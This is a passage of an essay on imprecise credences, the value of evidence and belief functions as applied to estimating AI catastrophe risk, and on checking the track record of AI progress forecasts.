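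However, she has to stick to the plan. Once the result is in, her credence is still 0 to 1, and either defence could be worthless. If one is slightly cheaper, applying the worst-case rule then would lead her to choose it, whatever the test showed. Planning ahead doesn't help in the safeguard case. If the catastrophe is coming, she can't do better than pay 20, which she already does without any tests.

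Evidence can even have negative value under a worst-case rule, though for a different reason. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn to draw from, and a bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The agent's credence in black is 1/2, so the bet is worth 1 to her. If she learns which urn the coin picked, her credence in black dilates from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, and she will decline the bet because its worst expected value is −1. She would therefore pay almost 1 unit not to be told.

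Maximality permits her to pay to avoid evidence in such cases but never requires it, and Bradley and Steele count this in its favour. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) shows that people with credal sets still value evidence in a weaker sense, because they can treat their better-informed future selves as experts. Some credal sets also avoid the problem. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a setting in which more informative experiments are always more valuable, even under a worst-case rule.

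These results are mostly about dilation. Inertia has a simpler effect. It leaves the agent's options looking the same to her after the evidence as before. An official with an inert credence about AI would therefore have little reason to support research into its risks, though Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more such research.

### Reasons for refusing

The lack of a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, is a good reason to distrust precise estimates. People have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can learn little from either about losing control of a superintelligent system. But they also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, since no event has a uniquely correct one. A poor reference class supports a wide range of probabilities, but it does not make a credence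 of 0.999999 in extinction as reasonable as one of 0.01.

A rough limit on the prior is often enough for a decision. *Bayesian Inference with Partially Specified Priors*, a forum post, describes someone who eats an unknown berry and then tests the plant for poison. The test is 99.9 per cent accurate and comes back positive. If she thinks the prior probability of poison was at least one in a thousand, the probability is now at least 1/2, and she should see a doctor whatever the exact figure. A strict evidentialist such as Joyce would still ask what evidence supports that limit.

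A stronger reason for refusing is that the truth may be something nobody has thought of. Suppose an analyst gives probability 0.1 to the catastrophe hypothesis from the example, 0.7 to its rival, and 0.2 to unknown possibilities, but can't say how likely a bad test result would be if one of those unknown possibilities were true. After one bad result, her credence in the catastrophe hypothesis could be anything from 0.19 to 0.36. After five, the range is 0.14 to 0.99, and after ten the lower end falls to 0.05, because an unknown possibility might have made every bad result certain.

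So unknown hypotheses can prevent a range from narrowing even when the priors are moderate. The analyst could assume that these hypotheses predict bad results no better than the catastrophe hypothesis does. She would then learn something, because the lower end would settle at 1/3, though that is still far from agreement.

Lohn suggests that experts should report this kind of ignorance separately, using the belief functions of Dempster and Shafer. Besides a probability, policymakers would ask how certain an expert is that a catastrophe will happen and how certain she is that it won't. The rest, up to 100 per cent, is ignorance. Under Lohn's conversion, a probability of 0.25 might come from an expert who is 25 per cent certain of catastrophe and 75 per cent certain that it won't happen, or from one who is 0.1 per cent certain that it will, 0.3 per cent certain that it won't, and otherwise ignorant.

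The difference matters a lot when combining several opinions. If two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 0.32 when the rest is ignorance, but only 0.04 when the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. An expert who reported complete ignorance would leave the others' combined belief unchanged, so this format can represent her ignorance without causing inertia. Lohn acknowledges that the new quantities are as hard to estimate as probabilities, and that the rules for combining them can give strange results.

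People who refuse to give probabilities can also say that good policy doesn't need them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. If a policy has the best expected result under every probability function in a credal set, even someone whose credence spans 0 to 1 should choose it.

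This is a good argument for those policies, but it doesn't extend to the most disputed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend measures such as open model releases, which they say would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone with a credence of 0 to 1 could not prefer such measures under maximality. Recommending them requires some view about how likely superintelligence is, or a principle that puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. A reader of their 2024 essay argued that, since the risk could also turn out to be high, governments should check that their policies would help in that case too.

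### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the first 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. On the four questions about AI benchmarks, AI did much better than participants expected. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and domain experts 24.6 per cent. The figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

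Later forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of them, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

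Despite these errors, the forecasts were definite enough for the results to count against them. Multiplying the probabilities for the four benchmark questions shows that the experts' forecasts made the actual results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. An α-cut with α = 0.1 would discard the superforecasters' view on this evidence. That would be too hasty, because the questions all concerned the same rapid progress and so were not independent, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Forecasters could also correct their forecasts. Todd says his own improved once he gave more weight to the recent, faster trend. Someone with a credence of 0 to 1 on every question would have had no definite forecast to correct.

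Other evidence also suggests that such forecasts contain information. Tournament participants did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked near the 3rd percentile among them. However, individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends, so much of the information in their forecasts may have been available without them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger study of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

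We can't learn much from this about whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to evaluate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better using the logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks.

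That conclusion is too strong, because their calculation assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1 per cent. About a hundred thousand forecasts would then be enough under either scoring rule, or about a thousand if all the events were that rare. Researchers could therefore use events such as floods or bank failures to test whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. For AI extinction, they would still have to assume that the skill carries over, because no one could ever score a forecast of extinction as having come true.
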